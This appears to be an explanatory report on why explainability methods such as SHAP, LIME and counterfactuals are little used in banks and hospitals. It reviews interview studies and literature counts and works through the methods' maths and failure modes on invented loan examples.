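# Why explainability research is little used in finance and healthcare, and why end-users are left to interpret AI decisions

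## What explanations of AI decisions are and who uses them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research concerned with helping people understand what a model does and why it produced a given output. A machine-learning model learns patterns from past records, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and applies them to new cases. People can follow a small model easily, but even the engineers who trained a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers cannot follow how it works, so researchers have developed many techniques to explain such models. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed roughly 400 contributions and dated the surge of interest to 2017.

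Explainability research often discusses banking and medicine because a bad credit decision or a missed diagnosis can do serious harm, and because both sectors are regulated. It is less clear how much either sector uses the techniques. This report examines the claims that banks and hospitals rarely use explainability methods in their daily operation, and that doctors, nurses and loan staff therefore have to interpret model outputs on their own.

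Suppose a nurse in an emergency department opens a patient's chart and sees an alert that the patient has a high risk of sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can quickly become fatal. Below the risk score, the alert lists three "contributing factors": a fast heartbeat, a high lactate level and an age of 74. These factors are invented, but such alerts are common. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a sepsis tool from the records company Epic Systems runs in more than half of US hospitals. In December 2022, nurses at two emergency departments in San Diego began receiving alerts from a different model, a neural network named COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes what the nurse sees: a warning, the model's top reasons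 for it, and a choice of replies. The nurse can record that there is no suspicion of infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately.

Suppose a model scores a customer's loan application as too risky, and an adviser at the bank must tell the customer why. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) found that advisers were the usual go-between at the three large Dutch banks it studied. The adviser did not build the model and has only a score and perhaps a few reasons to work from, but the customer wants to know what to do next.

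### Three things that people call an explanation

The nurse has an explanation of why this patient scored high now, which researchers call a "local" explanation because it covers one output. The nurse might reasonably want to know instead whether a fast heartbeat always has a large effect on the score, or whether the patient's medication has none. That requires a "global" explanation, which covers the whole model. Or the nurse might ask whether anybody tested the system on patients like the ones in this department, and how often it was wrong. To find that out, the nurse would need documentation of how people built and tested the system, including whose data they trained it on and who is accountable for it, because neither kind of explanation covers this.

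Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* states that clinicians can hover over the sepsis score to see which parameters the model takes into account, and that details of the model's development are available to the organisations that use Epic's software. This is the vendor's account of its own product. Even if it is accurate, the documentation goes to the hospital rather than to the bedside, and a list of parameters is closer to a description of the whole model than to an explanation of why one patient scored 8 and another scored 3.

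*Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) argues that a bank must be able to explain how its credit scoring model works in general and how it reached any single decision, including which characteristics counted most against the applicant. US law similarly requires a creditor who refuses an applicant to state the "principal reasons", a duty that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces back to 1976.

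People who agree that explanations matter can mean quite different things by "explanation". Kuiper and colleagues showed interviewees a list of ten kinds of information that might underlie an explanation, from the reasons for a particular outcome to the names of the people responsible for the system, and asked which mattered to supervisors. The two Dutch supervisory authorities wanted all ten for every use the researchers asked about. Interviewees at one bank, speaking about its money-laundering detection, chose four, which did not include the reasons for a particular outcome.

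### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough to read directly. The traditional example in lending is the points-based scorecard, which adds points for years in the same job, subtracts points for a missed payment, and produces a total that a clerk could work out by hand. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish degrees of readability. The most demanding is "simulatability", which means a person could work through the entire model in their head. "Decomposability" requires only that each input, weight and calculation make sense on its own. A list of several thousand rules may be decomposable, because every rule is plain, but not simulatable, because nobody can hold the whole list in mind.

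An interpretable model can still capture complex patterns. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) presents a credit model that keeps the additive structure of a scorecard but allows each factor to have a nonlinear effect. For instance, the tenth missed payment need not count the same as the first.

When people cannot read a model, they rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the fact. Because the explanation and the model are separate computations, they can disagree. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. *A Holistic Approach* points out that two post-hoc explanations of the same credit model can even contradict each other.

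Most of the post-hoc explanations that a bank or hospital might come across take one of a few forms:

- A feature attribution is a list of how much each input pushed one output up or down. The nurse's three factors are the top of such a list. The best-known tool for producing one is SHAP, and *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes what it looks like on a ward: the clinician clicks on a patient's predicted probability and gets a chart with red bars for the inputs that raised it and blue bars for those that lowered it.
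- A counterfactual explanation is a statement of the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) gives the example of an applicant whose loan would have gone through with an income $5,000 higher.
- A heat map lays colour over an image, such as a chest X-ray, to mark the regions that supposedly influenced the output.

A toolkit described in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) explains a model's prediction by letting a loan officer compare the applicant with past customers who had similar profiles and whose repayment records match the prediction. This comparison is arguably closer to how a loan officer thinks than a bar chart is.

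Whether a model counts as interpretable depends partly on the reader. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability as the details or reasons that make a model's functioning clear to a given audience. They class logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, as a transparent model, but note that non-experts may still need post-hoc explanations of it. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) goes further and treats explainability as a human factor that cannot be established by inspecting the model alone.

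An interpretable model can still be a black box to its main users if the organisation withholds the details. Kuiper and colleagues describe a mortgage system at a Dutch bank that ran on logistic regression with about ten variables, which is easy to interpret. The bank showed the staff who worked with it traffic-light colours and deliberately withheld the detail so that they could not game the system.

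### Five roles, five purposes

Between the computation and the patient or borrower stand several parties, and each wants an explanation for a purpose of its own.

| Role | With a sepsis alert | With a loan refusal | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data scientists who train the model | The modelling team | Debugging: finding errors and inputs that should carry no weight |
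| Vendor | The company that sells the software | The firm that sells the scoring system | Showing buyers what the product does and where its limits lie |
| Institution | The hospital | The bank | Approval: deciding whether to put the model into use and keep it there |
| End-user | The nurse or doctor | The adviser or loan officer | Acting on one case |
| Affected person | The patient | The applicant | Understanding the decision, contesting it, or doing better next time |

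One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. Epic is both the developer and the vendor of its sepsis model. COMPOSER was developed at the university whose hospitals adopted it, so its developers could consult the nurses directly. Regulators are outside the chain and mostly deal with the institution.

Papers use the word "end-user" inconsistently. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts expect from explanations under European data protection law, the end-user is the lay bank customer who receives the explanation. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to clinicians and loan officers. The second sense is more useful, because the professional who acts on an output and the person affected by the result need different things from an explanation, and using one word for both hides that difference.

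Their interests can also clash. *The explanation dialogues* uses a scenario in which a model grants credit when the predicted risk falls below 0.5, and a bank then explains the result to the customer. The researchers acknowledged that the bank and customer might be adversaries, but they set up the scenario so that the bank explained voluntarily and truthfully. That simplification is reasonable for a study of what lawyers want, but real applicants who are refused credit have no guarantee that the bank will explain its decision this way.

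End-users are easy to overlook. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes the explanation needs of six groups in finance: regulators and compliance officers, internal auditors, risk managers, data scientists, traders and portfolio managers, and retail customers. This choice of groups makes sense for an investment body, but it leaves out the loan officers and advisers who have to talk to customers.

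### Interpretation work

Interpretation work is figuring out what an output means for one case, whether to trust it, and how to justify acting on it. Ramachandram and colleagues describe this work in lending. A loan officer traditionally reviews credit score, income statements and employment history in a set order and then applies the bank's criteria. When a model is used, the officer also gets a recommendation and a few highlighted risk factors. This adds four tasks to the job: working out what those factors mean, relating them to the usual criteria, deciding whether to follow, modify or override the recommendation, and recording how the explanation affected the decision.

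The hard part for the nurse is deciding whether to trust an alert. The San Diego team set COMPOSER's threshold to catch 80 per cent of sepsis cases, and earlier testing had shown that about one alert in five was correct at this setting. A fast heartbeat may come from sepsis, pain, fear or climbing stairs. A feature attribution shows the nurse which inputs raised the score, but not whether sepsis caused them.

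The adviser's problem is more one of putting explanations into terms customers understand. At one Dutch bank, interviewees told Kuiper and colleagues that explaining the credit model to customers was technically possible. But the bank did not know which kinds of explanation different groups of customers would follow, and perhaps also needed a way for customers to ask questions. Until someone solves these problems, advisers have to explain the model's decisions themselves.

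Some interpretation is part of a professional's job. Nurses interpret thermometer readings, for example, and nobody considers that a flaw in the thermometer. The complaint worth testing is that end-users have to interpret AI decisions without the time, training, usable displays or expert help they need. Success means appropriate reliance, in which users follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

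### The two claims, and what would count against them

The first claim is that banks and hospitals rarely use explainability methods in operation, meaning on live cases in ordinary work. Surveys that found explanations attached to a large share of running models would count against it, and so would software logs showing that staff open them. Some institutions do use these methods. COMPOSER displays its reasons to nurses, clinicians in the hospital network can call up a SHAP chart for each patient, and money-laundering investigators at one of the Dutch banks receive SHAP output with every flagged transaction. These cases are little help in judging how common such use is, because institutions that publish accounts of their systems are probably not typical. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge this about their own site, a large academic centre with a strong interest in both sepsis and clinical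 computing.

The use of explanations is hard to measure. First, an explanation can be available but go unread. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes a hospital's sepsis score whose designer had included the percentage that each factor contributed, but the figures were "hidden too deep in the interface", and most of the clinicians interviewed ignored the score itself. Second, the answer depends on whose use is counted. According to CFA Institute, most explainability tools suit technical users. If data scientists run SHAP every day to debug their models, developers do use explainability research, though it might still be little used by everyone else. Third, a bank that runs an interpretable model may not need post-hoc methods. Kuiper and colleagues found this in credit risk management, where regulation pushes banks towards logistic regression,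 so low use of post-hoc methods there does not show that the research has failed to reach banks.

The other claim is that end-users have to interpret AI decisions without support. It would be evidence against this claim if end-users were properly trained, had time set aside for the work, or had other staff doing part of it. If unsupported end-users were found to rely on AI appropriately anyway, the claim would still be true but much less worrying.

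The early evidence is mixed here too. Clinicians in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration* could not see why an obvious case of sepsis scored lower than a doubtful one, and their years of experience did not help them. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, reports complaints about opaque algorithms and a belief that final responsibility belongs to the clinician. By contrast, the San Diego team surveyed the nurses beforehand, held teaching sessions, changed the alert in response to their comments, and had physicians check the model's outputs before nurses saw any. The Dutch investigators were trained to read model output, and at one bank separate quality analysts checked how good that output was. However, Kuiper and colleagues heard this from the people who build, own and oversee the models, and investigators who review flagged transactions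 might describe the arrangement differently.

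## How much explainability research reaches banks and hospitals

Researchers have tried to measure the reach of explainability work by interviewing model builders and counting how many published papers went beyond the laboratory. The interviews cover more of banking, and the counts cover more of medicine.

### What companies did with explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) believed *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* was the first study of how organisations use explanations. It draws on interviews with roughly 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists in technology and financial services whose teams had no explainability tools. The model-monitoring company Fiddler Labs led those interviews. The other 30 or so people came mostly from members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. About half of this second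 group were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Neither group included loan officers or nurses, so the study records what builders and managers said their organisations did.

The organisations in the second group did use explanations, but only a few kinds. Feature attribution was by far the most common, usually using Shapley values, which SHAP is based on. No interviewee reported deploying a global explanation. Over half of the organisations favoured influence functions for tracing an output back to the training records that most affected it, but only one had deployed them. A firm that explains insurance models hoped to show drivers which past customers had most affected their premium, but the calculation took too long and kept returning the same few highly unusual drivers.

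Engineers were the most common audience for explanations, which they mainly used to check a model before launch. Bhatt and colleagues list eight example deployments. Five gave explanations to engineers, and one each to loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. The only healthcare example involved finding errors in applications to Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme, so none of the eight helped a clinician treat a patient.

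One firm in the study, "Organization A", helps financial institutions explain credit-risk models. An institution's data scientists train a model, and its risk analysts stress-test it. Decision-makers then review the outputs and decide whether to override them. Next, Organization A computes Shapley values, which the risk analysts review before launch to check that the model relies on the inputs a person would use. Loan officers could also see these values, and customer support staff could use them to make statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Such statements give applicants little help in working out what to do next. The firm did not yet show the values directly to borrowers, though it hoped to.

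The study's main finding is that most deployments did not serve "end users affected by the model", who in lending are the borrowers. Loan officers, who are end-users as this report uses the term, did sometimes receive explanations, but much less often than engineers. Interviewees' reasons for keeping explanations in-house included slow computation, privacy risks and attributions that reflected coincidences in the data.

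The data scientists who had no explainability tools mostly wanted them for engineering too. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain cases, which inputs they could drop, and whether new data had drifted from the training data. Those in finance also wanted help with the internal audit that their models had to pass. Some companies without these tools needed to explain underwriting decisions to customers or answer complaints, so there was some demand for explanations outside the modelling team.

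### What has changed since 2020

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. The studies published before 2022 describe staff improvising explanations with little guidance or support. Many of those published since 2023 describe companies setting explicit goals for explainability, writing requirements for it and auditing their models against them. Developers also customise SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter to their audience. LIME is another attribution tool, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. In healthcare and finance, developers now more often have the explicit job of designing explanation features, which they do with domain experts.

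This is good evidence that some explainability methods are used outside academic research. However, most of it comes from practitioners' accounts of their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. People who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI may also work at companies that take it unusually seriously. The review also left out studies that dealt only with end users, academic researchers or public-sector developers, so it would exclude a study of only a university team that builds a model for its own hospitals, like the developers of COMPOSER in San Diego.

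Developers who regularly use explanations do not always use them well. In several of the studies, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand, and in one, this led participants to explain away suspicious model behaviour. Companies increasingly ask end-users to test products, but usually only after settling the core features, and often through go-betweens such as user-experience researchers. Deng and colleagues conclude that such testing mostly uncovers problems in a finished design and does little to shape the design.

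Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked a narrower group about software that works with text. Between December 2023 and September 2024, they contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15, about two-thirds of them from industry. Every interviewee used SHAP, LIME or both, but this does not show how common these tools are, because the researchers only invited people with experience of explainability or interpretability.

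Eleven of the 15 interviewees said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their purposes. Most wanted explanations so that they could justify a model's outputs to other people and win their trust. One data scientist at a consultancy described doctors and patients who "fear" models that give no reasons. But the interviewees found that an explanation that made sense to them could be unclear to clients and project partners. An engineer without medical training also struggled to understand explanations of a model's decisions on medical texts.

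Explainability was a main requirement in the work of seven interviewees, an extra feature for five, and not a consideration for three. The seven included both interviewees who described finance projects. The interviewees also said their usual methods become infeasible for large language models because the models are too big. If banks and hospitals move more of their work to such models, some of the progress Deng and colleagues describe may not apply to them.

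Together, these studies suggest that many companies with their own modelling teams routinely use attribution methods during development. We cannot infer from them what share of banks do so, or how many loan officers see the results.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

An explanation method is unlikely to be ready for a hospital or bank if nobody has tested it on the people it is meant for. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. They searched the titles and abstracts for signs of human testing, then read the 253 papers that remained. They concluded that 128 papers, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

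That figure is almost certainly too low. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" to come just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". It would miss an abstract reporting that twelve radiologists rated a set of heat maps, even though that is the kind of test the researchers were looking for. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may be off, but point out that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 per cent. However, they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five evaluated its method with users, nearly 30 times the share Suh and colleagues found. The two reviews cover different papers, but one in five seems a more believable rough estimate than one in 140. Even at that rate, most proposed explanations are not tested on people.

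Many of the tests that researchers did run were weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and some relied on two or three specialists. Many evaluations only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no.

Reviews of medical research report more contact with users. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) covers 62 studies of software that advises clinicians. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 371 studies that applied explainability methods to radiological cancer scans. A third review, by Mohamed and colleagues, covers 69 cancer studies. Its results are taken here from the summary in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance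 for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026).

| Review | Papers covered | What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI in any field | Tested the method on people | 128 (0.7%) |
| Abbas and colleagues | 62 on clinical decision support | Physician feedback, usability testing or pilot deployment | 18 (29%) |
| Mohamed and colleagues, via Barki and colleagues | 69 on cancer | Left clinicians out of development or evaluation | 83% |
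| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 on cancer imaging | Validated the explanations in any way | 193 (52%) |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | The same 371 | Validated them with experts or users | 104 (28%) |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | The same 371 | Reported integration into decision support | 45 (12%) |

The 18 studies in the Abbas review range from interviews with a few specialists to a trial on a hospital dashboard, and all are counted equally. The review also dropped studies that scored below five on a ten-point quality checklist, and one of the ten points was for involving clinicians or other end-users. This favoured studies with clinician involvement, so the share of such studies in the wider literature may be lower than 29 per cent.

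For the review's figures to be consistent, the 83 per cent must include cancer studies that left clinicians out of one stage but involved them at another. According to Barki and colleagues, the same review found that 73 per cent of studies left clinicians out of system design. If 83 per cent had involved no clinicians at all, the figure for design would be at least 83 per cent. Barki and colleagues also report that 87 per cent of the studies did not assess their explanations rigorously, which is arguably the more serious shortcoming.

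Summaries can also understate how much research exists. The abstract of the Abbas review refers to an absence of research on the fidelity (faithfulness) of explanations, clinicians' trust or usability "in real-world settings". Barki and colleagues repeat this as a finding that no such research existed among the 62 studies. Yet the body of the review counts 16 studies that measured fidelity and nine that asked clinicians to rate explanations. The abstract is consistent with these counts only if "real-world settings" is read strictly.

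*Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation. It found that many imaging papers validate a heat map only by its looking plausible or by anecdotal comments from clinicians. Few papers of any kind measured whether explanations made clinicians more accurate, helped them judge when to trust the model, or affected how efficiently they worked. A radiologist's approval of a heat map in a study is weak evidence that it would help during a busy shift.

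### What publication counts cannot show

Of these counts, the 45 cancer-imaging studies that reported integration into decision support come closest to operational use, but Fotopoulos and colleagues add that few of them reached clinical deployment. In the Abbas review, most of the studies without physician involvement tested their models on past records or offline, away from patient care. The claim of low use therefore looks right for explainability methods published in medical journals.

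Hospitals may use explanations more often than the counts above indicate, because they mostly get AI through products, and a vendor can add an explanation to a product without publishing a paper about it. Epic's sepsis score is in use at hundreds of US hospitals, and the company says clinicians can see the parameters behind it. A feature like this could reach more clinicians than all 371 imaging studies together without changing any of the counts.

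More than half of the cancer-imaging studies, 200 of the 371, came out in 2024, the last year the review covered. Even a successful method would need time for further testing, regulatory approval and purchasing before a radiologist could use it, so the low deployment rate is also partly due to how recent the studies are.

Other medical AI also gets little testing. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of more than 900 AI-enabled medical devices with US marketing approval, 717 of them for radiology. Of those 717, the review found that 33 had been tested prospectively, meaning on new cases as they arose, and 56 had been tested with a human using the device. If products already on the market get so little testing with people, the poor record of explanation methods may be due as much to the habits of medical AI research as to anything about explainability.

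Counting papers also gives every method equal weight, although practitioners mostly use a few. SHAP appears in 21 of the 36 studies that Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed, and interviewees in the Dhaini study mentioned it more often than any other tool. A field could have a large effect on practice through one method that everybody uses, even if thousands of others were never adopted. The claim therefore depends on the share of running models that have explanations attached, not the share of papers that reach a bank or hospital.

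The second quantity also depends on how many opaque models are in use. Fayaz, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* that deep neural networks have been slow to enter routine clinical practice, partly because clinicians are reluctant to use tools whose decisions they cannot follow. A hospital without such a model has nothing to explain, so its lack of explanations is not a failure to use the research. If Fayaz and colleagues are right about the cause, better explanations might increase the use of both the models and the research. But the wide use of Epic's sepsis tool, which many clinicians find opaque, suggests that hospitals will sometimes buy a model without a satisfactory explanation.

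### Unused, or used by someone else

The phrase "little used" covers two situations. Researchers publish many explainability methods, perhaps with a few examples, but no organisation takes them up. Other methods are in regular use, but by people who build or check models rather than by those who act on the outputs.

The second situation is more common in banking. A bank with its own modelling team has engineers who can run SHAP and risk analysts who want to see the results, and both groups have reasons to do so before a model goes live. Some explanations also reach people outside these groups, such as the loan officers at Organization A's clients and the money-laundering investigators at one of the Dutch banks. US lenders must also tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, whatever method they use to find them. Banks do use explanations, but the people who deal with customers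 seem to get a small part of what the technical staff see.

Most published medical prototypes never ran on live patients, but some of the tools that hospitals do run display contributing factors beside a score. When a hospital buys a model, the engineers most likely to use explanations work for the vendor. They could rely on SHAP every day while building the model without anyone on the hospital's staff ever seeing an attribution.

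## How explanations are computed and where they go wrong

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between one person's score and a reference score. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a 2024 survey in which SHAP and feature importance were the methods UK financial institutions used most.

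### Shapley values, worked by hand

Take an invented model that predicts the risk of default from two facts about an applicant.

| High debt | Missed payment | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 |

An applicant with both debt and a missed payment has a risk score of 0.60, and the bank refuses the loan. The Shapley method measures how much each problem contributed by starting from a reference applicant with neither, who scores 0.10, and adding the problems one at a time. If the debt is added first, it raises the score by 0.20 and the missed payment raises it by another 0.30. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 0.10 and the debt adds 0.40. Each problem's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is 0.30 for the debt and 0.20 for the missed payment. These add up to the 0.50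 difference between the two applicants' scores.

With more inputs the principle is the same, but there are many more orders to average over:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the full set of inputs, and S is any group of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have values from the reference. The bracket is the change in that average when input i joins the group, and the fraction makes every order of adding inputs count equally. With two inputs, both weights are one half.

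Shapley values divide the gap between a model's output and a reference score among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive method has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the gap, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. Their proof doesn't determine which reference score to use.

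### The choice of reference

Suppose the bank compares the same applicant with a group in which half the people have high debt and nobody has missed a payment. The group's average risk is 0.20, so the gap to explain is now 0.40. Giving everyone in the group the applicant's debt raises the average to 0.30, and giving everyone a missed payment instead raises it to 0.40. Averaged over both orders, debt gets 0.15 and the missed payment gets 0.25. The model and the applicant are unchanged, but the main reason for the refusal has switched from the debt to the missed payment. Half the group already shares the applicant's high debt, so debt accounts for less of the difference between the applicant and the group.

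In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) found a milder version of this in real loan data from the US lender Lending Club. They trained a five-input model on the data and examined a high-income borrower whom the model would have rejected. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00, which suggests that they had nothing to do with the rejection. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, each had an attribution of 0.02 or 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the top reason both times, so changing the comparison group changed only the supporting reasons.

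Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the reference to suit the question. A refused applicant probably wants to know how they differ from people who got a loan, so accepted applicants are the natural reference. But a loan officer who sees only a bar chart cannot tell which reference was used. The software will run with any reference, so a bank can deploy explanations without solving this problem, and the loan officer has to interpret a figure that depends on somebody else's choice.

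### How LIME fits a local model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its many variants, divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Split the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the columns of a loan application, the words of a clinical note or patches of similar pixels in a scan.
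2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some parts switched off at random. In a loan application, switching off a part means replacing the applicant's value with another one.
3. Run every copy through the complex model and record the output.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients are the explanation.

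The linear model g is the one that minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where f(z) is the complex model's output for copy z, and π(z) is the weight, which shrinks as the copy gets further from the original.

The invented applicant has only two facts to switch on or off, so there are four possible copies. Suppose a copy with one fact changed gets a third of the original's weight, and the copy with both changed gets a ninth. The best fit gives debt a coefficient of 0.35 and the missed payment 0.25. If all four copies count equally, the coefficients are 0.30 and 0.20, which match the first Shapley calculation. Nothing about the applicant determines which weighting is right. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, and worked out a weighting that always reproduces the Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, is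 in effect LIME with those weights.

The fit that gives 0.35 and 0.25 also predicts a default risk of about minus 1 per cent for an applicant with neither problem. This does no harm if people use the fit only near the case it was made for. More seriously, a straight line may fit badly even there. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a highly nonlinear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggested measuring the fit and showing the result to the user. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise warns that the linear approximation can be very different from the network it is meant to explain. LIME produces a chart even when the fit is poor, so a user who does not see the measure of fit cannot tell whether the chart is reliable.

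### Searching for a counterfactual

To find a counterfactual, a program changes the applicant's inputs and runs each altered version through the model. Among the versions that would have led to a different decision, it returns the one closest to the original. Suppose the bank lends when the predicted risk is below 0.25. Removing the invented applicant's high debt lowers the risk to 0.20, which is enough, while removing the missed payment only lowers it to 0.30. The counterfactual is that the bank would have approved the loan if the debt had been lower, even though the missed payment was the main reason in the second Shapley calculation. An adviser who sees both explanations would need to understand that changing the biggest contributor to a score does not always change the decision.

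Defining "closest" is the hard part. If the bank lent at any risk below 0.35, either change would be enough, and the developer would have to decide whether removing one missed payment is a smaller change than paying off thousands of pounds. A program that only counts how many inputs changed would treat the two as equal. It might then produce advice the applicant can't follow, such as not to have missed a payment last year.

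*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in the same job and a loan 100,000 dollars smaller. Developers can prevent some bad advice by telling the program which inputs it may change and in which direction. But they need to write these rules for each input and for combinations of inputs, since an applicant who spends ten more years in a job also gets ten years older. If the bank doesn't do this work before launch, the adviser has to notice that the advice is useless and work out something better.

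Even a change the person can make may not help, because a counterfactual describes what would change the model's output, which can differ from what would make the person a better borrower or a healthier patient. For example, a drug that slows a patient's heartbeat might lower a sepsis score without treating the infection. *Pitfalls of Explainable ML* (Verma and Dickerson, 2021) points out that most explanation techniques are not causal, so they are a poor guide for a clinician who wants to intervene.

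### Correlated inputs

SHAP and LIME work by changing some inputs while holding others fixed. This goes wrong when inputs move together, as the size of a loan and the monthly repayment do. Replacing the repayment but keeping the loan amount may create an applicant with a very large loan and a tiny repayment. The model's training data had no such applicants, so its output for them means little, but that output is still used to calculate the attribution.

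One solution is to draw the replacement values only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs that stay fixed. Merrick and Taly show that this can give credit to inputs the model never used. In their example, a model recommends whether a removals company should hire someone, based only on whether the applicant is male. In their invented data, everyone who is good at lifting is male. For a man who is good at lifting, this version of SHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, although the model ignores lifting. Someone checking the model for sex discrimination would conclude that it relied on both facts equally. KernelSHAP ignores the correlation, so it can rely on impossible people, but here it correctly gives lifting no credit.

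Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, tested how much correlation between inputs affects the accuracy of explanations. They work in model review at the Bank of England, but the views in the article are their own. They created datasets of 50,000 records with 50 inputs each, in which they knew how strongly every input affected the outcome. The inputs were independent in one version and mildly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.20. They trained four kinds of model, applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. They repeated the experiment 500 times.

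The rankings agreed almost perfectly when the inputs were independent, but with correlated inputs the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In some runs it was negative. Inputs among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten, and inputs with little or no effect took their place.

Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the process that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model may rely on the "wrong" one and still predict well. An accurate explanation of that model would count as an error in their experiment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people should not read attributions as facts about what causes default, but weaker evidence that the attributions misdescribe the models.

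Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related inputs and reporting one figure for each group, such as "credit behaviour". This requires someone who knows the data well, and they say developers rarely do it. When correlated inputs are not grouped, the resulting chart can be misleading, but a bank may still launch the tool because the chart looks the same as a good one. A loan officer cannot see the problem and may explain the decision to a customer by citing an input that hardly mattered.

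### Random sampling and computing time

The Shapley formula needs the model's output for every possible group of inputs. Two inputs make four groups, 20 make over a million, and 50 make about a thousand trillion. Some kinds of model have shortcuts. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. For models without a shortcut, software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several ways to do this, including sampling combinations of inputs and the weighted regression that KernelSHAP uses.

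Sampling makes the explanation partly random. Merrick and Taly used 100 randomly chosen reference cases to explain a model's forecast of bicycle rentals. The hour of the day got an attribution of -10, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from -36 to 15, so it was unclear from this sample whether the hour had raised or lowered the forecast. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1. At the time, the official KernelSHAP software displayed a warning if someone used more than 100 reference cases, which may well have encouraged people to use too few.

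LIME has the same difficulty. Ribeiro and colleagues described it as fairly robust to sampling noise, but Knab and colleagues cite several later studies that found its explanations could change considerably between repeated runs or after small changes to the input. Martens and colleagues warn that running approximate SHAP twice on the same applicant, with different random seeds, can produce different sets of important inputs. Developers can make the explanation repeatable by fixing the seed, but this does not make it more accurate, and it hides the variation that would have warned people about the problem.

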